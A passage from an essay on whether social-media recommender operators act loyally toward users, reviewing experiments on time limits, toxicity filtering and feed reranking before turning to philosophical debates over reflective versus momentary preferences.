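Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with lotteries, because their value is much easier to calculate than that of a post. The analysis covers 284 Americans, who first revealed how much they liked or disliked risk. In each round, they then chose a lottery from a list of ten, with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their estimated value to the participant. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost an imaginary platform less to pay out. Participants knew there were two algorithms and which one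 had made each list, but nobody told them how they differed.

The biased algorithm cost participants about $0.70 in expected winnings per round. They seem to have noticed something, because they took the top lottery only 21% of the time on the biased lists, compared with 45% on the others. After ten rounds with each algorithm, every participant received $1 that she could spend to improve her chance of getting the algorithm she preferred for the last ten rounds. She had an even chance if she spent nothing, and each additional percentage point cost two cents, so the whole dollar bought certainty.

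On average, participants spent $0.14 to get the better algorithm. The amount each person spent was almost unrelated to how much more they had won with it. Those gains, the time saved and the order of the algorithms together explained about 3% of the variation in spending.

Schleef concludes that offering people a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them. That is plausible, but the prices in the experiment make the result hard to interpret. Going from an even chance to certainty would have raised a participant's expected winnings by about $0.35, half of $0.70, but it cost $1. A participant who understood everything would have kept her dollar whether the better algorithm helped her a little or a lot, so the lack of a relationship between gain and spending is partly a result of the design. Still, the people who did spend money were basing their decision on something other than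 how much they stood to win.

These participants also had an easier task than Ruth would, because they saw the odds of every prize, while she can't see what a post will do for her before she reads it. Making her pay extra for the recommender that served her would also be an odd kind of loyalty, since a client doesn't pay an investment adviser a second fee to make the advice honest.

### Limits as a stated wish

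Ruth may like the posts in her feed but want to spend less time on them. In that case a better ranking won't help, but a time limit might. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied this wish through an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. In spring 2020, participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day in total.

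The researchers randomly assigned two treatments. The first was a bonus of $2.50 for every hour participants cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. During that time, they used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39%) less than people without the bonus. They still used them for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had evidently weakened the habit.

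The second treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and the app closed when the time ran out. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% set one tight enough to affect them at some point, and 78% still had one in the last weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits feature for three weeks, and about 58% would give up some money for it. When the researchers had them weigh the bonus against a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus partly as a reason to use their phones less. Unlike the participants in the lottery experiment, these people knew what they were buying and had already tried it for three weeks.

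The limits participants set would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use. The actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed the limit when they reached it, as most versions of the app allowed. Participants also moved about 12 of those 22 minutes to other apps on the same phone, where they were less likely to have set limits. That might suit Ruth if she wanted to get away from Facebook, but if she wanted her evenings back, she gained about ten minutes.

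The versions of the app differed in how long people had to wait before they could extend a limit. For some there was no wait, for others it was 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and a last group couldn't extend it at all. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief, explain the reasoning. If temptation fades quickly, someone who decides now about using an app in a few minutes' time will choose something closer to what she prefers on reflection, and she can still get in when she has a good reason. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time, let people override a limit immediately. (Whether the Ruth who set the limit has any right to bind the Ruth who wants to extend it is a question for a later section.)

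### How much use do people wish they could avoid?

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on these apps. Their model has two parts. The first is temptation. When a person plans ahead, she values using the apps for a time x at u(x), but when the moment comes she acts as if the value were

u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of the temptation. If γ is above zero, she uses the apps for longer than she would have chosen in advance. The second part is habit. Past use builds up a stock s, which follows the rule

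sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the habit fades. A larger stock makes her want to use the apps more.

For their main estimate, they assume that the limits removed temptation entirely, which makes the direct effect of temptation 22 minutes a day. This is a cautious assumption, since people kept postponing their limits. But using the apps less today also weakens the habit, so she uses them less tomorrow, which weakens it further. A simplified version of the arithmetic shows how this adds up. If every minute cut eventually leads to a further cut of 0.54 minutes, the total is

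22 + 11.9 + 6.4 + … = 22/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 48 minutes

and 48 minutes is 31% of 153.

The 22 minutes come almost directly from the experiment. The other 26 depend on the model, including its assumptions about how demand responds and how fast habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect the limit feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance. But weighting the sample to resemble American adults increases the estimated effect of self-control problems.

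Individuals also vary widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If an operator cut everyone's use by 48 minutes a day, it would take away time that many users were glad to spend and do too little for those with the most severe self-control problems.

A limit that people set for themselves isn't perfect evidence of a reflective wish either. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 people, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered contracts that committed people to going to the gym. Many took up the contracts and exercised more, but some of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and uncertainty about what the contracts were worth to them. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept their limits for weeks, while the gym experiment measured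 a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. People who set stricter limits were also more likely to say they wanted to cut down. This is a good answer to the objection that the limits were a mistake, though it doesn't show how many people would have set them without encouragement.

A newer study supports letting people choose their own targets. ScienceAlert reports on a 35-day experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues (2026) in which 149 volunteers tried to reduce their phone use. Those who picked their own goal cut their use more, on average, than the others did. The sample was small and the design different, so the study doesn't replicate the estimate of 31%.

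### Does silence count as an answer?

According to the 2026 brief, most large platforms and devices have tools for setting limits, but outside experiments people rarely use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. A platform could take this low use as a sign that its users are content, and some of them are. About 42% of participants in the 2020 experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones.

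But the same experiment shows that not asking for limits is weak evidence that people don't want them. Before it began, 34% of participants said they were "not at all" interested in setting time limits on their apps. Yet 89% of the people who later got the feature set a limit tight enough to affect them at some point. Even if the other 11% all came from the uninterested group, about two-thirds of that group set such a limit, and by the same reasoning at least a third of the group still had one at the end.

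This has two possible explanations. People may not know that they want a limit until someone shows them an easy way to set one, in which case most users don't ask for one largely because menus are badly designed. Or the participants may have been going along with a survey that encouraged them to set limits and paid them for taking part. Many kept their limits for weeks after the final survey, which favours the first explanation, but both are probably true to some degree.

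Neither of them lets an operator treat silence as consent to whatever it does now. But the operator has to guess what Ruth wants until she says so. If it sets no limit, it acts as though she wants as much of the feed as she can take, and if it sets a default limit, it acts as though she wants less. The least presumptuous course is to ask her. Allcott and colleagues suggest that regulators could make platforms regularly prompt users to consider a limit. Such prompts would be one way for an operator with a duty of care to make a reasonable inquiry into what Ruth wants.

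Many users will ignore the prompt as well, so the operator has to guess what they want. It could use a small sample's answers to predict everyone else's, as Khambatta and colleagues did, but the predictions would often be wrong. In their study, the article with the highest predicted rating was among a person's actual top three out of ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. People who answer surveys may also want different things from people who don't.

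Users' behaviour can help correct such guesses. Peña-Albert et al. (2026) studied tools for digital self-control and concluded that designs will probably work better if they respond to how ready a user seems to change, judging by what she does in the app, than if they rely only on what she reports. If Ruth dismisses every suggestion of a break, the operator has evidence that she may not be ready for breaks, even if she once said she wanted them.

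How far an operator may act on a guess about what Ruth wants should depend on how easily she can notice and undo the change. Moving the pensions explainer up a few places because similar users wanted to read it is a small step, and telling her why gives her a chance to object. Closing the app at ten every night because similar users like that is a much bigger step, so the operator should wait until she asks for it.

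## Do changes meant to improve a feed improve users' well-being?

People who read an article matched to their ideals said right afterwards that it had left them better off, but one article can't have much effect on anyone's life. An operator that changes Ruth's feed for months can ask whether she ends up happier or healthier than she would have been without the change. Several teams have run experiments of that length. Their results look inconsistent at first, and one suggests that hiding toxic posts made people feel worse.

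### What well-being scales measure

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sorted theories of well-being into three families, and philosophers still mostly use his classification. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, and many count only the wants she would keep if well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

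Each of psychologists' scales fits some of these theories better than others, though none was designed to match them. A rating of current mood suits a hedonist. (The table of Ruth's three posts used a mood score, so that column measured well-being as a hedonist would.) A life-satisfaction rating, in which Ruth scores her life as a whole from 0 to 10, comes closer to a desire theory, because she judges by her own standards. The fit is still loose. She might be satisfied only because she doesn't know her business partner is robbing her, and a desire theorist would say her life is going worse than she thinks.

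Clinicians use symptom scales such as the GAD-7 for anxiety and the PHQ-8 for depression. People who fill in the GAD-7 report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of seven problems, such as nervousness or trouble relaxing. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 21. The PHQ-8 works the same way for eight symptoms, including low mood, bad sleep and feeling like a failure, for a total of 0 to 24. These scores mix two theories of well-being, because they count both unpleasant feelings such as fear, which matter to hedonists, and parts of health such as sleep and concentration, which most objective lists include.

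A symptom score is a much weaker measure of whether someone is getting what she wants. If Ruth is campaigning to keep a hospital open, she may lose sleep over it and her score may rise, but she may still think the campaign is the best thing she has done in years.

### A filter that hid toxic posts

Americans say in surveys that platforms shouldn't amplify divisive posts, so filtering out the nastiest ones seems like an improvement. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter with a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension hid posts and comments that scored above 0.33 on Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and on the main feeds the posts below moved up. Perspective estimates what share of human raters would call a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave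 a discussion. For half of the filtered group, the extension also hid posts that a second classifier flagged as dehumanizing opponents, but this made no detectable difference to the results.

The researchers used two control groups. One saw its ordinary feeds. For the other, the extension hid about as many posts as the filter did, but chose them at random. If people felt worse merely because posts disappeared from their feeds, the random-hiding group would feel worse too.

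The experiment ran once during the 2024 US election campaign and again in the summer of 2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, the main analysis covers the 664 who used the extension and answered a survey after six weeks. The filter cut the share of toxic content in what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%.

People with the filter scored 0.15 standard deviations (σ) higher than the control groups on a combined index of anxiety and depression symptoms. Anxiety was 0.7 points higher on the 21-point scale, and depression was 1.0 point higher on a version of the PHQ-8 rescaled to 27 points. After twelve weeks the index was still 0.13σ higher, though fewer people answered that survey. Hiding posts at random had no detectable effect, so the harm seems to have come from losing the toxic posts in particular.

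A 0.15σ worsening in symptoms is about a third the size of the benefit that another trial found from four weeks with the mindfulness app Headspace. If symptoms followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the filter would have worse symptoms than a randomly chosen person without it about 54% of the time.

The most alarming result is a rise of 12.1 percentage points, from about 31%, in the share of people above the usual cutoff for moderate symptoms on either scale. Scoring above this screening cutoff doesn't amount to a diagnosis. The size of the rise is a little odd. On the depression scale alone, the share rose by 10 percentage points. Before the experiment, only 3.8% of participants had the lowest score that counts as moderate. If a similar share scored one point below that, adding a point to everybody's score would have moved only about 4% of people across the cutoff. Either the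 filter had larger effects on people near the cutoff or chance inflated the figure. The researchers had not planned the cutoff analysis in advance and treat it as exploratory, so the 0.15σ estimate is more reliable.

### Why would a cleaner feed make people lonelier?

Of the explanations that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested, loneliness had the most support, rising by 0.34σ while anger and fear of missing out barely changed. The researchers suggest that hostile posts also provide company. When Ruth's cousin rants about the council, the post is unpleasant, but she also learns from it that her cousin is around and what people she knows are arguing about.

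Other patterns fit this account. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances and fewer from big accounts. It was about 0.17σ for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21σ for those who mainly used X, but close to zero on Reddit, where people gather around topics and often don't know each other. The harm was also larger for Democrats and Republicans than for independents. Of the toxic political posts in participants' Facebook feeds, 48% favoured the reader's own party and 11% favoured the other (the rest were mixed or unclear). The filter was therefore often hiding angry posts from people's own side, and users in the 2023 Twitter audit tended to want such posts.

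Politics can't fully explain the filter's harm, though. The filter did a lot of harm on Facebook, where only about 9% of the toxic posts that participants got were political.

The loneliness result is also weaker than the main one. The researchers added the loneliness questions after seeing first-round results in the wrong direction, so only about 170 people, all from the second round, answered them both before and after six weeks with the filter. A programming error dropped one of the scale's three questions. When the researchers added later answers from the first round, the estimate fell to 0.21σ. Loneliness is a likely channel, but it should be tested again in a study designed for that purpose.

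### What participants had not asked for

Nobody in the experiment requested a filter. The advertisements offered a paid chance to improve one's experience of social media and didn't mention hiding posts. Afterwards, people with the filter were no more likely than the others to report that their experience had changed. That is good experimental practice, since it means they weren't reacting to the idea of a filter. But it also means the study only indirectly tests how a filter affects people who want one, as many users do. A user who turns on a filter knows why she sees fewer posts, so she is less likely to conclude that her friends are posting less. Toxic posts probably also upset her more than they upset most users.

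But the filter would have the same side effects even if she asked for it. She would lose her cousin's rants, and since she couldn't see what was missing, she might never connect the filter with feeling cut off.

More than half of those who enrolled are missing from the main analysis. Dropout rates were similar in the filtered and control groups, which makes serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. The team aimed to recruit about 2,578 people and got little more than half that number. All participants used social media on desktop computers, and the extension didn't affect their phones. The result still holds when the researchers analyse the data exactly as preregistered, with an estimate between 0.12σ and 0.14σ.

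The study also measured only the filter's effects on readers. Toxic posts harm the people they target, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues say platforms should keep moderating them. They would prefer that platforms label toxic posts but let readers open them, let users set their own thresholds, or moderate posts from friends less strictly. These options are sensible guesses and would give Ruth more say, but the experiment didn't test any of them.

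### Five new rankings

A much larger experiment found no such harm. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to either their ordinary feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit or one of five altered versions. The researchers collected data for about six months around the 2024 election, and participants with altered feeds had used them for three or four months by the last survey.

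The first ranking moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second did the same and also moved toxic and outraged posts down. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets.

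The team measured well-being with the WHO-5, on which people report how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and found their days interesting. Across all five rankings, well-being changed by an average of −0.003σ. Given sampling error, the true average effect probably lies between −0.04σ and 0.03σ. The rankings could therefore have slightly helped or harmed well-being on average, but the study would have detected an average harm as large as the filter's.

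The rankings did change other things. Political polarisation, measured by how people feel about the two parties and about having friends in them, fell by 0.027σ. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An index of people's reported experiences on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038σ. It combines answers to questions such as whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. An objective-list theorist might give this index more weight than the WHO-5, because it covers friendship and knowledge.

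The rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary for general readers, offers two possible reasons. The team hadn't first tested the rankings on users and improved them, and more news about the other party may be "kind of a downer".

These figures also have weaknesses. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent around ten minutes a day on the three sites, so it probably left most of their scrolling unchanged. The team expects larger effects on polarisation if a platform adopted these rankings, partly because the change would reach phones and politicians and journalists would adapt what they post.

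### A quieter Bluesky

Another way to improve a feed is to change whose posts users see. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which William Brady and colleagues built three feeds for 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, who used them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", gave less weight to people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely. Brady told Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* that the aim was "evening the playing field for user voices" and that the team made no top-down decision about content. The second claim is hard to reconcile with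 a ranking that made toxic posts less likely to appear, even though the ranking didn't remove them.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

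Users may enjoy Bluesky without being better off, since a person can enjoy an app that keeps her from sleeping. The filter experiment did not measure how much participants enjoyed theirs. The researchers also built the engagement feed used for comparison, and it may have been better or worse than a real platform's.

### Leaving altogether

In 2018 Hunt Allcott and three other economists paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. An objective-list theorist might count that lost knowledge as a loss of well-being, though a hedonist could ignore it.

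Facebook's owner, Meta, took part in a larger version of this experiment before the 2020 election. According to Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025), it involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and eight of its 27 authors worked for Meta. More than a quarter of the participants stayed away for six weeks, and the rest for just the first week. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations.

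Using social media less, without quitting, may not improve mental health. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments in which researchers told young adults to keep to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Participants' mental health didn't improve, but most of them went over the limit, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of telling people to cut down than about the effect of doing it.

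### How can all these results be true?

| What changed | Compared with | Outcome | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension hid toxic posts | Ordinary feed, or random hiding | Anxiety and depression symptoms | 0.15σ worse |
| Five new rankings | Ordinary feed | WHO-5 well-being | No detectable change |
| Less weight on extreme users | Engagement feed built by researchers | Enjoyment of Bluesky | Higher after the election |
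| Left Facebook, 2018 | Kept using it | Subjective well-being | 0.09σ better |
| Left Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | Left for one week | Happiness, depression and anxiety | 0.06σ better |
| Instructions to cap daily use | No such instructions | Mental health | No improvement |

The benefit of leaving Facebook may not come from avoiding harmful content, so a filter may not deliver part of it. Someone who leaves stops seeing insults, but she also stops comparing her life with her friends' holidays, gets her evenings back and loses touch with a few people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that escaping the comparisons raises her well-being by 0.20σ and losing touch lowers it by 0.11σ, for a net gain of 0.09σ. A filter that reduces her contact with friends but leaves the holiday photographs in place would bring some of the harm and none of the benefit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues propose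 a similar explanation.

The conflict between the filter and the ranking that demoted toxic posts is harder to explain. Both relied on Jigsaw's classifiers, and three of the same researchers worked on both studies. The demoting ranking changed well-being by only 0.003σ. The gap between the two results is more than two and a half times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it if both experiments measured the same thing. The most likely explanation is that demoted posts stay in the feed. A post by Ruth's cousin might drop from fifth place to twentieth, but Ruth would still find it if she kept scrolling, whereas the filter removed it and left no sign of it. The studies also used different scales, and someone can be as cheerful as before on the WHO-5 and still lie awake more often. The filter's true effect may also be smaller than 0.15σ, but nobody can say how much of the gap that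 explains until another team repeats the experiment.

### What an operator has to keep checking

An adviser who recommends a fund must keep paying attention after the client buys it, and an operator with a duty of care has a similar obligation when it changes a feed. The charity running Ruth's feed could have hidden toxic posts with good intentions. Surveys would have supported the change, and users wouldn't have complained because they wouldn't have noticed it. Only measuring users' well-being could have revealed the problem. Stray and colleagues likewise advise anyone who makes such changes to watch for unintended harm.

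The charity would need a control group and enough people. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations is roughly

n = 15.7/d²

which comes to about 700 people per group for an effect of 0.15σ and about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05σ. Comparing each person's answers before and after, as the filter experiment did, can reduce these numbers. A large platform could easily afford such a trial, and a small one could at least look for the bigger effects. Either should measure more than one thing, since a feed can leave cheerfulness alone while making people lonelier.

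A company that sells advertising has another reason to be careful with this evidence, because it has a financial interest in the conclusion that filtering toxic posts harms users. Stalinski's *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* describes an earlier experiment in which hiding toxic posts for six weeks reduced the time people spent on the treated platforms and the number of advertisements they saw. The finding that a filter harms its users may well be correct, but a loyal operator would have to look just as hard at evidence that would cost it money to act on, and would try the labels and user-set thresholds before concluding that toxic posts should stay.

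Another difficulty is that much of the benefit of less polarisation goes to other people. The ranking that added news reduced polarisation by 0.044σ but made users' own experiences 0.068σ worse. The Law Commission's test for pension trustees offers a reasonable way to handle this. It depends on whether members share a concern and how much acting on it would cost them. The 0.068σ drop is small, so the operator would mainly need to find out whether its users cared about reducing polarisation.

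### Why the average doesn't settle Ruth's case

All these results are averages. An average harm of 0.15σ is what the researchers would find if the filter made every user worse off by 0.15σ. It is also what they would find if the filter made 40% of users worse off by 0.6σ and the other 60% better off by 0.15σ, since

0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.15

In that case most people would be better off with the filter, and a fiduciary who withdrew it from everyone would fail most of her principals. Similar differences could underlie the null result for well-being in the five-ranking experiment.

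Comparing subgroups helps a little, though each subgroup's estimate is still an average. In the filter experiment, the estimated harm was 0.05σ among people who started with the fewest symptoms and 0.22σ among those who started with the most, but chance could explain the difference. If the pattern is real, an operator should be most cautious with users who are already struggling.

With Ruth's agreement, the operator could experiment on her alone by switching the filter on and off and asking her each week how she is. Suppose her weekly score varies by 0.5σ for reasons unrelated to her feed. By the earlier formula, adjusted for that variation, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6σ would take about 11 weeks with the filter and 11 without. Detecting 0.15σ would take about 175 weeks of each, or nearly seven years in total. A five-month trial could therefore detect serious harm from the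 filter, but it would probably miss an effect of average size.

For a user who has expressed no wish, the average effect is still the best evidence available, and it currently counts against hiding toxic posts from her without telling her. But if Ruth has asked for the filter, the operator should tell her that people who got one without asking became somewhat more anxious and low, perhaps because they saw fewer of their friends' posts, and offer to exempt her friends' posts. If she still wants it, the operator can switch it on and ask her after six weeks how she has been. Suppose her symptoms are a little worse by then, but she wants to keep the filter anyway. On a desire theory, she may well be better off with it, while a hedonist would need to know whether her relief at not reading the insults outweighs the worse symptoms.

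## Does a reflective preference have more authority than a momentary one?

A desire theorist can say that Ruth is better off with the filter only if she really wants to keep it, which is hard to judge when a person wants incompatible things. The model of a user with two systems includes the assumption that she really wants what the reflective system wants. Some defenders of that assumption think a considered wish belongs to her more fully than an impulse does, while others think a considered wish is less likely to rest on ignorance or error. A wish may be entirely hers and still badly informed, so the first reason can apply when the second does not.

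### Wanting to want something

The best-known argument about ownership of desires comes from a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside his own critique. Frankfurt starts with ordinary desires, such as wanting a drug, and adds desires about those desires. In his terms, a person has a "second-order volition" when he wants a particular desire to move him to act. A creature without second-order volitions, which Frankfurt calls a "wanton", may be good at getting what it wants but doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

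Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts with equally irresistible cravings. The first hates his addiction and always fights it. When he gives in, he can reasonably say that the force moving him is not his own, because he has sided with his desire to abstain. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which desire he should act on. The third is delighted to be addicted and would try to renew his craving if it faded. Frankfurt holds that the third addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have resisted it.

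Suppose Ruth clicks on the political quarrel while wishing that such things didn't tempt her. An argument for serving her wish could then run as follows:

1. A fiduciary should serve the person, and not simply whatever moves her.
2. Some of a person's desires are more fully her own than others.
3. She makes a desire her own in this sense by wanting it to move her.
4. So a loyal recommender should serve the desires by which Ruth wants to be moved.

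Frankfurt defends only the second and third steps, since he was writing about free will. He says that people can be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming second-order volitions. If Ruth decided on a whim that she wants to want chess videos, that wish would be her own on his account, even if it were unwise.

He also distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. His example is a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand the addicts he treats, but does not want to take it. Ruth may likewise wish she shared her brother's excitement about football without wanting to spend her Saturdays watching it. If a survey asks whether she wishes she liked football more, she will say yes, but an operator that then fills her feed with football will have misunderstood her.

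### What would she want if she knew more?

Other philosophers emphasize information. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts and nobody tells her what to value. A desire might fail this test because it depends on a false belief or an atypical experience, or because she picked it up from other people and could never have acquired it from experience of the thing itself. But Brandt accepted that a desire could be so firmly fixed in childhood that no facts would change it, and his definition counts such a desire as rational.

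Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which includes his 1986 essay on moral realism, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, but clear fluids would help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has the same character but knows every relevant fact and reasons without error. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is roughly what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if Lonnie-Plus were about to take his place.

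The wording matters because someone with full information may want different things for herself than for her less informed self. Ruth-Plus already understands pensions, so the explainer would bore her, but she might well want Ruth to read it.

Railton's argument has two main premises. The first is that a desire based on ignorance is a poor guide to someone's good, as people often discover with hindsight. The second is that a person's good must be able to appeal to her, so his view starts from her own constitution rather than a list of worthy activities. Railton tries to satisfy both by giving her information and leaving her otherwise unchanged.

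This doesn't give reflection itself any special authority. Lonnie could have thought about his milk all afternoon and still wanted it, because he couldn't detect dehydration by introspection. Eventually, by luck, he buys a bottle of 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, and he feels better. Over several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever knowing why. Railton thinks people's wants often move towards their interests through this kind of trial and error, although he stresses that the process is unreliable and that some people never discover what they need.

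Ruth's impulses may therefore reflect lessons she couldn't explain in a survey. But she can learn them only if she connects effects to their causes. If a late evening of quarrels makes her irritable at lunch the next day, she may blame something more recent.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought a similar idea into public policy with *Nudge* (2008). In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reconstruct Thaler and Sunstein's argument from its main example, a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever food is most prominent. The manager has to put the food in some order, but she can't base it on what customers choose, because their choices depend on the order. So she should pick the order that makes customers better off, "as judged by themselves".

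For Thaler and Sunstein, a reflective preference seems to be the choice a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. An operator ranking posts is in much the same position as the cafeteria manager in their example.

The first three conditions resemble Railton's. Complete self-control is different, because requiring it means treating Ruth's choice as a mistake whenever she gives in to temptation. If the question is whether her reflective wish should override her impulse, a test that includes this condition presupposes the answer.

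### Why should the higher desire win?

In his reply to Frankfurt, Watson points out that a second-order volition is only another desire. If Ruth wants to read the quarrel and also wants not to be moved by that desire, the second desire adds to the conflict without giving any of her desires more authority. She could also be a wanton about her second-order volitions, and not care which of them prevails. A third-order desire would raise the same problem.

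Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He said that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question arises. Watson finds this reply either arbitrary or an admission that a desire gets its authority from the commitment rather than from the levels.

Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing any value in doing so. A person's values are the aims and principles they would call part of a good and defensible life when calm and not deceiving themselves. Watson says people usually start by asking what is worth doing, and only afterwards form wishes about their own desires.

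This restores some authority to reflection, but people often value an activity because they have an appetite for it. Someone who could get all her nourishment from tasteless capsules would lose something even if she never felt hungry again, because part of what she values is eating with an appetite. A feed's operator therefore shouldn't assume that an enjoyment lacks reflective support just because it begins with an impulse.

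The other qualification is that some wishes sound reflective but aren't. Watson describes a woman who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong. She feels guilty at the thought of it, but on consideration sees no reason to stay married. Her aversion comes from her upbringing, not her values, although she would probably express it in moral language. If she were asked in a survey what she ideally wanted, her answer could easily reflect that aversion.

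### Can one person know what every option is like?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that the appeal to a fully informed self was unworkable. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), he restates one of his reasons with the example of a first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would need to know what each would be like for her. But once she had experienced some of them, she could no longer experience the others as someone who had never kissed anyone. Some experiences change what later ones would be like for a person, so there may be no single viewpoint from which she could judge them all.

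This difficulty is manageable for most of what a recommender does. Ruth can see more quarrels one week and fewer the next, and the first week won't keep her from judging the second fairly. The difficulty becomes serious when she is choosing what sort of person to become. After five years of following politics closely, she may find her old evenings of gardening videos unbearably dull, and she can't compare the two lives impartially.

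Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, limits the informed self's recommendations to what it could reliably convey to the actual person. That restriction would suit a recommender well. If Ruth could never understand the only case for changing her feed, the operator has little reason to think it is acting on her wishes.

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good should want to improve them. Changing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires make things good for her, there seems to be nothing for a better-informed desire to get right. Sobel replies that a better-informed desire can get right what the options are like, and that someone who wants a thing under a false idea of it doesn't fully want that thing. People at an ice-cream tasting, for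 example, clean their palates between flavours so that they respond to the actual taste of each one, and the organisers needn't have any view about which flavour the tasters ought to prefer.

This is a good answer, and Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available, despite his earlier objection. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that they are more plausible than their critics maintain. But this answer favours whichever of Ruth's wishes is better informed, and that can vary. She knows how absorbing the quarrel is when it is in front of her at eleven at night, but she doesn't know how she slept until breakfast.

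### Is there a consistent Ruth underneath?

The economists worry instead that Ruth's true preference may not exist. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The workers' appetites when they chose influenced even a decision made a week ahead, which looks like a reflective one.

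In another experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for the framing to matter so much, but we can't tell from the results which price is mistaken.

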